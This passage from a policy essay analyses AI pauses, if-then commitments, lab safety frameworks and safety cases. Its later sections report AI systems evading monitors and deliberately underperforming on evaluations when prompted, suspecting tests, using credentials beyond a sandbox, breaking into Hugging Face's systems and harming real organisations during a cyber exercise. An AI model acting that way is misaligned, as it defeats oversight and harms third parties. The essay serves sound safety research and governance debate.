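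A project with few chips may also gain less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as small as 20-fold. The formula is therefore more reliable for a rival with a tenth of a frontier developer's chips than for someone with a few machines.

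Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. If a hidden project with 10% of the leader's computing power made a discovery of that size on the first day of a pause, its wait would fall from 27 months to less than four, giving inspectors little warning.

However, a project could catch up with the paused leader without causing a catastrophe. If a dangerous system would take ten times as much computing power as the leader's last model, the project with 10% would need 53 months to reach it. A pause that starts well below the dangerous level therefore lasts longer, but nobody knows how far below that level current systems are.

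Regulators could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient annually, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years, which a single H100 could reach in less than ten hours. Scher and colleagues argue from this trend that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so a long halt must also stop research on algorithms. The projection looks too steep given the evidence that small models gain less from better algorithms, but slower gains would not remove the problem.

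Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for a few years, and possibly for much longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. How long a pause lasts depends heavily on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a third country caught up.

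### What the time is for

Whether a few years are enough depends on who is supposed to solve alignment.

| Who does the work | Time needed | What the halt must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment researchers | Possibly decades | Experiments on existing AI systems |
| Automated researchers | Perhaps a few years, if they can be made trustworthy | Capable models and a great deal of computing power |
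| People with enhanced intelligence | More than a decade | Biological research and enhancement of people |
| Emulated human brains | Unknown, probably long without AI help | Brain research, and computing power to run the emulations |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows for the possibility that human researchers would need decades of dedicated work to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it if alignment turned out to be easier than feared.

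Automated research is the main hope for solving alignment during a short pause, and Carlsmith considers it the best use of the time. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble, partly because systems strong enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous. A halt would at least let people test the automated researchers without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

The rules of a halt could also hinder alignment research. Claude's work on alignment failures at Anthropic, for example, consisted largely of inventing and testing new training methods, but the draft treaty treats unapproved methods in monitored runs as a sign of forbidden research. Regulators would need to let alignment researchers try new methods without helping people build more capable models, and the two kinds of work often overlap.

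Yudkowsky and Soares would enhance human intelligence first, because they think even today's geniuses are not smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to make the enhancement work, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the alignment research. If the method worked only on embryos, the future researchers would also have to grow up. Enhanced researchers would still think at biological speed, and some might seek power.

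Brain emulation would avoid the problem of speed. An emulation reproduces the workings of a human brain in software, so people could run many copies at once and make them think faster. Carlsmith thinks this technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Many more people and a lot of AI labour could shorten the wait, but he expects slow experiments on real brains would still make emulation take longer than automated alignment research.

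Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment or strengthen the halt itself, and Scher and colleagues would want years for such problems even if alignment proved easy. But enhancement and human-only research probably will not finish if the halt can last only a few years. People who favour them have to believe that states can enforce a much longer halt than Carlsmith thinks they can.

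### Who approves the next step

Before a halt can end safely, somebody has to judge whether the next system is safe. Carlsmith thinks the regulation of aircraft and medicines offers a workable model for doing this within one country. A company submits a safety case to a regulator, which examines the evidence and grants or refuses approval. Some of the evidence may be secret, such as details of the company's training methods, but the company can share it because the regulator is not a competitor and can punish employees who leak.

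Rival countries have no such regulator. Suppose the United States wants to train a new model and submits a safety case to an international body. The body needs to know how the model works, but some of its staff are Chinese or might secretly work for China. American officials would expect their methods to reach Beijing immediately, and China would have the same worry about its own safety cases. Secrets from approved work would also help any hidden project in either country, which would shorten the time the pause could hold.

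The rivals could share everything, but the leader would give up its lead in algorithms for an agreement that might later collapse. They could refuse to approve anything, but then the halt would have no planned end. Or one coalition could impose the rules on everyone else and approve its own systems, which would avoid sharing secrets but give it enormous power. Carlsmith hopes that more neutral evaluators or AI-assisted verification might help avoid these problems. For instance, an AI evaluator could read the secret material, report only a verdict and then be deleted. Both countries would have to trust the evaluator, which is difficult when they don't know whether anyone can make trustworthy AI.

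Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. Such a project would solve much of the problem by making the rivals partners, but they would have to agree on who controls it and what it builds. The draft treaty starts with an executive council of the United States and China, and whichever country was behind in AI might have reasons other than safety to delay approval for the other.

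### How a pause can backfire

A pause could build up an overhang. Suppose a ban stops large training runs for two years but chip production and research continue at their old pace. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the first run after the pause could have 25 times the computing power and nine times the efficiency, equivalent to a 225-fold increase in computing power. Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in smaller steps and could have learned from each model. Carlsmith also worries about how the accumulated progress would affect a society that has not adapted to it.

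The size of the jump depends on what the pause does not restrict. Restrictions on research would reduce the stock of unused methods, and restrictions on construction would reduce the stock of unused hardware. Sanders proposed restricting construction in a separate bill in March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A planned exit could also proceed in stages. Carlsmith argues that restraints should keep applying at each new level of capability, instead of the race resuming unaltered after a single pause. This deals with the overhang if countries choose to end the halt, but if the agreement collapses, every country with a stock of chips has a reason to use them at once.

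Restraint may also concentrate power. Carlsmith is less concerned about ordinary domestic regulation, because a regulator can restrict a technology without building it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it grounds an aircraft. He worries more that international restraint could lead to a single worldwide AI project, or to one country with enough military power to stop all the others. An organisation strong enough to hold back the United States and China would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting expiry dates for their powers.

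Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because as few as one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. But their team's earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of permanently locking in a bad regime as medium for both a halt and continued light regulation, and high for a race run by the US government. The case for a halt on these grounds therefore depends on whether light regulation can last, which the team doubts.

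The worry about losing ground to authoritarian states is an argument against restraining first. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China. If the United States paused alone, it would lose some or all of that lead. The Sanders–Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its domestic pause would start without waiting for either. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to this, and answered that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments. That is a fair point about self-regulation, but it does not address China.

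A treaty that freezes every country in place would preserve the American lead, at least until approvals required countries to share secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that their version gives up that lead, but argue that racing is worse. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss this trade-off, since permanent authoritarian rule would also be a disaster. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead, then use its strength and the benefits of AI to get other countries to cooperate. This would make democracies less likely to lose ground to authoritarian states, but it would concentrate power in the coalition.

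A pause might also come too early. If leakage limits it to four years, each year researchers spend studying weak models leaves one less for more informative ones. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, since chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, regulators have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. They also have to control who runs AI that can substantially automate AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

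This reply is less speculative now than when they made it in November 2025. If the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill are right that current models can automate research, a treaty that mainly covers training is already out of date, and inspectors would also need to know what existing models were doing. The objection that a pause would be too early is much weaker than it was in 2023, but a halt now would have to be more intrusive than one that started then.

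Finally, a halt could become permanent. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has no condition for ending, whatever researchers learn about alignment. A later Congress could repeal it, and a ban that people can reconsider is less final than extinction. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that people could keep to that decision forever, because any restraint would be imperfect. If he is right, even a ban meant to be permanent would eventually fail, and its supporters would still need a plan to solve alignment before then.

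### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

A narrower ban might avoid some of these drawbacks. In the working note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought proposes restricting only training runs that are both very large and aimed at particular dangerous abilities. The most important is the ability to automate AI research, including chip design. Forethought argues that this ability could turn easily controlled AI into superintelligence before anyone has time to respond. The restriction would also cover other potentially catastrophic abilities, such as engineering pathogens.

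Only an international project would be allowed to do such training. Companies could still build other advanced systems, either with permission and oversight or, in a looser version, without permission as long as they avoided the forbidden abilities. Because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, inspectors could test models during training and even work inside the companies. A company would risk severe penalties by cheating and could still make large profits by complying.

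Forethought also proposes that governments use grants, prizes or promises to buy to pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Examples include AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Some of these tools would be useful even if a rival had them. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could share in most of the benefits of AI.

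The forbidden ability is hard to separate from the permitted ones. Forethought admits that third parties might modify an allowed model to do forbidden things. It compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance. But fraud is separate from most of what a bank does, whereas a model that is good at programming and mathematics already has much of what AI research requires, so a company trying only to build a better programming assistant could still produce a better AI researcher.

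Casar's "skinny bill" would face the same difficulty. A law could instead regulate what developers do with their models, for example by limiting how much AI research they hand over to AI. Developers could then keep selling programming tools to everyone. But inspectors would have to watch the work inside the companies, and other countries would need some way to check the result.

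## Gating each step with if-then commitments

An if-then commitment delays developers only when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, whereas a halt stops them before anyone knows whether the next model is dangerous. People who expect dangerous AI within two years and people who never expect it can agree on if-then commitments, because the sceptics think these will require little more of developers than some testing.

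Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in the companies concerned.

### One commitment from end to end

The first step in writing an if-then commitment is to identify a threat. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that could serve as thresholds, or "tripwires". A model might guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, or help a modest state programme make far deadlier ones. It might give such a state the hacking abilities of a top intelligence service, greatly speed up the discovery of software flaws, make mass persuasion much cheaper, or automate AI research. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive soon and that, without safeguards, would carry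 a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He left out risks with a cheap fix because developers can just apply it.

The first capability is being able to advise as well as a human expert on how to make such a weapon. Few people know how to make one, and fewer still want to. A model with this capability would make that knowledge available to everyone who can use the model.

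The developer then has to say how much help is too much. In Karnofsky's version, a model crosses the threshold if it would give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance (more than 10%, for example) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

Nobody can run that experiment, so developers need substitutes. They could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Karnofsky calls the hardest test that a developer could run in practice a "limit eval". Most testing starts with a much cheaper test, such as a set of questions about biology. A model that does badly on questions easier than the real task is probably far from the threshold, but a good score proves little, so the developer then needs to run a harder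 test. A model that passes even the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it has crossed the threshold.

Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting the dangerous advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appear.

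Finally, somebody has to interpret the results and decide what to do. Early policies gave this job to the company's own leadership, sometimes with its board. The Carnegie primer expressed hope for qualified outside auditors and, within a few years, regulation, because voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits.

### Why the alarm has to sound early

Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between two tests. The alarm therefore has to sound at a level below the threshold, and the gap must be at least the most that a model can gain from one test to the next. With a smaller gap, a model just below the alarm level at one test could cross the threshold before the next.

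The margin also has to allow for error. Someone may later get more out of a model with better prompts or tools, which is why OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Call this possible underestimate e. If development continues while the company builds its safeguards, the model gains a further amount d. The full condition is:

T − A ≥ g + e + d

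A developer can manage with a smaller margin if it stops as soon as the alarm sounds, because d is then zero, but it needs a much earlier warning if it is unwilling to stop.

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, defined its safety margin in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, and would set the warning threshold about sixfold below the dangerous level. A model just under the warning threshold would then reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level after another fourfold increase.

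How much time this leaves depends on the pace of progress. If computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier overhang example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a sixfold margin lasts about eight months. A fourfold increase takes about six of those months, leaving less than two to finish the safeguards. If a three-monthly test flags the model first, about five months remain.

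No margin works if abilities jump by more than g. Critics of conditional pauses also point out that by the time one developer's model fails a test, others may be close to the same capability. *Coordinated Pausing* offers a partial answer, in which a developer whose model fails pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Such a pause would not stop hobbyists from improving a model whose weights are already public.

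A wide margin also causes false alarms, which gives companies a commercial reason to narrow it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to move an alert that a model has set off if Google judges the model still far from the critical level. Moving the alert could be honest recalibration, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from wishful thinking.

### Anthropic's versions 1 and 2

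Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a range of capabilities with a set of safeguards, which became stricter at higher levels. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe. It required strong protection against misuse, and security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to defeat. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write tests for it before training ASL-3 models.

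Version 2, in October 2024, separated the thresholds from the safeguards, so that a model could need extra protection for one ability but not another. It set two main thresholds, for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Staff had to report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision. If the full safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave similar assurance. Otherwise it would withdraw the model and pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough, though Version 3 changed the promise to pause. Anthropic might also lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

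Version 2 had its main test in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards were ready, so no pause was necessary. Supporters had hoped the policy would work this way. Some critics had also expected this outcome, arguing that ASL-3 was largely a list of security measures that a well-funded company could always complete and then continue scaling.

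### Seoul, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a general version of the same promise. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments where appropriate, and to explain how it would stay below them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. OpenAI distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing dangers, from Critical ones, which could create a new kind of danger. For example, a model with High cyber capability might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while one with Critical capability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to catch significant risks sooner.

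| | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower levels for some of these and for misalignment | Each company sets its own |
| Safeguards | Security and protection against misuse; at High cyber capability, also protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Security levels, plus case-by-case deployment safeguards supported by a safety case at Critical levels | Each company explains how it will keep risks below its thresholds |
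| If safeguards are missing | No deployment at High; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release; for AI research, no high-risk internal use either; development may continue if security is adequate | "In the extreme", no development or deployment |

The last row shows the largest difference. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer quoted Google as saying that it would pause deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model outran its safeguards. The current framework requires deployment safeguards for external releases and for risky internal uses of models that can do AI research. Further development requires only security safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state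 groups. But Google can accept a lower level if it matches the security of comparable models elsewhere.

Both companies account for rivals with weaker safeguards. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but it has to announce this, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. These clauses are reasonable for a single release, but if several companies use them, the least careful developer influences the standard for all the others.

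OpenAI also doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards are adequate. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and senior management accepts or rejects its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't address the level of assurance.

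### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Version 2 of its framework contains no safeguard standard for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

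OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet new security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It had also paused some training for two weeks because agents running another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it was holding back its largest planned training run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones.

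That large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, but limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

The commitment clearly had some effect. OpenAI delayed valuable work, and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. But the rule called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote the specification, checked its own compliance and approved going ahead. The rule could be read leniently as letting each activity resume once its own safeguards were ready, but on a strict reading even the smaller training runs should have waited for a published standard.

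Google's best-known restriction in 2026 was on release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September the company withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find a model's risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. Neither text names a capability at which every developer must stop training.

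In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets both sets of rules. The document has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond the law.

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise to pause could become enforceable there once the company writes it into that framework. The risk of a fine makes a cautious company's promise more credible, but it also gives every company a reason to promise less.

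### The dispute of 2023

When the first policies appeared, people worried about AI disagreed sharply over whether they would lead to a pause or prevent one.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for if-then commitments in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A pause needs a reason to start and a condition for ending, and he thought that most calls for an immediate pause lacked the second. A responsible scaling policy has both, because development stops when tests show a dangerous capability and resumes when the developer can show that the model is safe. As long as the tests are good, every model is either too weak to cause a catastrophe or there is evidence that it will not cause one. Hubinger recognised that for the most capable models this evidence would have to come from understanding the model itself, which researchers did not yet know how to do.

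He also argued that policymakers were already concerned about AI and needed something specific to enact. If a company followed such a policy, it would show that the policy was practical, and governments could then make it compulsory.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who leads the French nonprofit SaferAI, compared Anthropic's policy with established risk management standards such as ISO 31000. He argued that a company should first state what probability of a given amount of harm is tolerable, and then show that it stays below that level. It should also search systematically for dangers that nobody has listed. The scaling policies instead began with a few chosen capabilities and used vague words such as "substantially" in place of probabilities. Campos also objected that the name implied scaling was responsible before anyone had shown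 this, and he proposed calling the policies voluntary safety commitments.

Karnofsky's weapons threshold illustrates the point about probabilities. If each attempt to make a weapon with the model has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 19% with two attempts and 88% with 20. The threshold is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself show whether the risk is tolerable.

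Supporters could answer that nobody knew how to estimate such probabilities for AI, and that waiting for good estimates would have left companies with no policy. Karnofsky defends the early policies this way, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". He also calls for better quantitative risk estimates.

In *We're Not Ready*, the essay that warned against banning only large training runs, Karnofsky took a position between the two. The world would pause immediately if the decision were his alone, but since it was not, he saw scaling policies as a good compromise with people who were less worried. He also acknowledged that, as critics stressed, companies and governments might treat the policies as an adequate substitute for regulation. A year later, in the Carnegie Endowment primer, he wrote that regulation should be stricter than anything AI companies would choose for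 themselves.

All three wanted more than voluntary promises and disagreed mainly over whether these policies would help achieve that. The results so far are mixed. Companies did adopt the policies, and their frameworks became a model for law in California and Europe. Lawmakers there adopted the requirement to have a framework but not a fixed trigger for stopping, the feature that led Hubinger to call the policies pauses. However, the policies have helped companies plan. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as conditional red lines that give a company a roadmap for keeping safety and security level with capability. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them partly because it had known for more than a year and a half what they had to achieve.

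People in the field still argue about the politics of conditional rules. Some think the focus on them used up time when lawmakers might have accepted direct limits on training, while others saw almost no interest in such limits.

### Lines that models have already crossed

A later proposal is to work out which if-then commitments people would have written in 2020, before they had grown used to today's models, and have companies act as if they had made them. One plausible commitment is that developers should pause if an AI system shows what looks like deception or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done both, so under the proposal companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully put them in place.

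This is a good argument against moving thresholds just because models have reached them. Someone in 2020 had no product to release and no competitor about to overtake them, so their judgement may have been less biased. Supporters add that a pause should begin when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it technically met the condition.

But people in 2020 knew much less. They might have expected a model that deceives its testers to be close to escaping human control, whereas researchers have since found deception in models far too weak to escape. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many tests then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A better rule might let companies revise a threshold only before a model reaches it, or only if they explain publicly what they have learned that makes the old one wrong. The proposal also has a weak exit condition, because safety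 researchers may never agree on which safeguards are enough.

### Why misuse is easier to gate than misalignment

In the weapons example, the adversary is a person. A developer can describe that person's skills, budget and time, hire people to attack the safeguards, and count how often they succeed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is clear what this number measures, even if people disagree about whether 91.5% is enough. When someone finds a new trick, the company can block it.

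With misalignment, the possible adversary is the model. OpenAI lists five claims that a developer might try to establish about a misaligned system:

- The model cannot act autonomously.
- It applies human values even in new situations.
- It follows instructions correctly even when they are vague.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access or permissions to do harm.

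The first claim becomes false as models improve. The second and third concern situations that nobody has tested, and a model may behave well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. The last two are easier to check, because a red team can try to get harmful actions past the monitors. But the team can test only the strategies it thinks of, and limiting what a model can reach also makes it less useful.

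Astra's results show how these measures can diverge. OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible hacking tasks, along with decoy systems they were not supposed to touch. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, which suggests Astra is better aligned. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without their monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found little sign that Astra does this unprompted, but the monitors are meant to catch such behavior if that finding is wrong.

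The frameworks are correspondingly vague about misalignment. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's version 2 called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and reduced the risks of misaligned goals, without saying what would make the case convincing. OpenAI's framework requires only better security for a model with High self-improvement capability, equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant. Better security helps prevent theft, but it does much less to address the risks of a model that the company itself is using to build the next one.

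OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is also hard to detect early. One sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is that for several months AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. After three months at that speed, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so an alarm based on this sign would leave no safety margin.

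For the same capability, Karnofsky asks for a plan to prevent or detect AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, ideally one backed by a wide consensus of alignment researchers. He adds that the science is young and that nobody knows when such a plan will be possible. A company that took this condition literally would have to stop at the threshold without knowing how to meet the condition, so its if-then commitment would become an open-ended halt that its rivals had not joined.

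## Whether a safety milestone can be demonstrated

Under an if-then commitment, a developer has to test what its model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough for those capabilities. If the capability tests underrate the model, the commitment never takes effect, and if the safety tests overrate the safeguards, the delay ends too soon.

### Inability, containment and alignment

A developer that wants to go ahead can make three kinds of claim. An inability claim is that the model cannot cause the catastrophe in question. A containment claim is that the model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it or the people misusing it. An alignment claim is that the model would not cause the catastrophe even if it could. As models improve, inability claims become false and developers rely on containment claims instead. If a model could defeat the safeguards, developers would have only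 the alignment claim left.

Inability is the easiest to show, because the developer can try hard to prove itself wrong, but even the hardest practical tests rarely give a clear answer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR found it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable results, and thought it probably could not do the whole job, but was uncertain. METR was not paid for the work. It had the same kind of access as customers, plus some information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary before METR approved it.

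Anthropic's test for biological weapons had a similar result. Expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, an earlier Claude model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model was still below its threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Unless a developer sets that score in advance, the people interpreting the result also decide what counts as crossing the threshold.

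A containment claim is harder to demonstrate because someone is trying to break the safeguards. Testers who make n attempts without a success can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 gets through, they need about 30,000 consecutive failures, and the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

When the attacker is the model itself, developers rely heavily on monitors, often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything suspicious. The containment claim then includes an inability claim, that the model cannot get past the monitors. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have followed this problem through 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts in May about how AI systems might become harder to audit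 and monitor. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

Alignment is the hardest of the three to demonstrate because it requires showing what a model would do in situations that testers cannot stage, such as a real chance to escape human control. More tests of the same kind do not help if the model behaves well only when someone is watching.

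### What a safety case adds

A developer can combine these claims in a safety case, which gives the evidence for each and shows how they support the conclusion together. A reviewer can then challenge one step without disputing the whole argument.

The part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. It also claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in some contexts, deliberate tampering, and how far safeguards would limit the damage.

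Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is pervasive and nobody has noticed it. For that second case, it relies mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each of these makes undiscovered misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and that together they make it very unlikely. Combining them this way works best if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons. Models that recognise tests could undermine at least two of them, the alignment tests and the experience of earlier models, because Anthropic learned about those models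 partly by testing them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case.

Outside reviewers have shown that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. That evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

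METR had fewer complaints about a separate safety argument on sabotage. Its reviewers read an unredacted version and judged in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly. A safety case gives reviewers specific claims to check, provided they can read all of it.

### What the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 found

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone. In one alignment test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios,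 compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked the older model, Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. By September, incidents in cybersecurity tests had led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from very low to low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. A fall from 39% to 3.1% would therefore be a large and important improvement.

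UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) makes that result harder to interpret. In AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The low rate of unsafe acts in the sandbox is evidence of alignment only if the model would behave the same way when it thought the situation was real. If it nearly always suspects a test, the low rate could be due to better motives or to better detection of tests.

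The 96% figure does not show that the model was pretending. A perfectly aligned model might also notice that a scenario looked artificial, and a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. AISI and Anthropic also used different scenarios.

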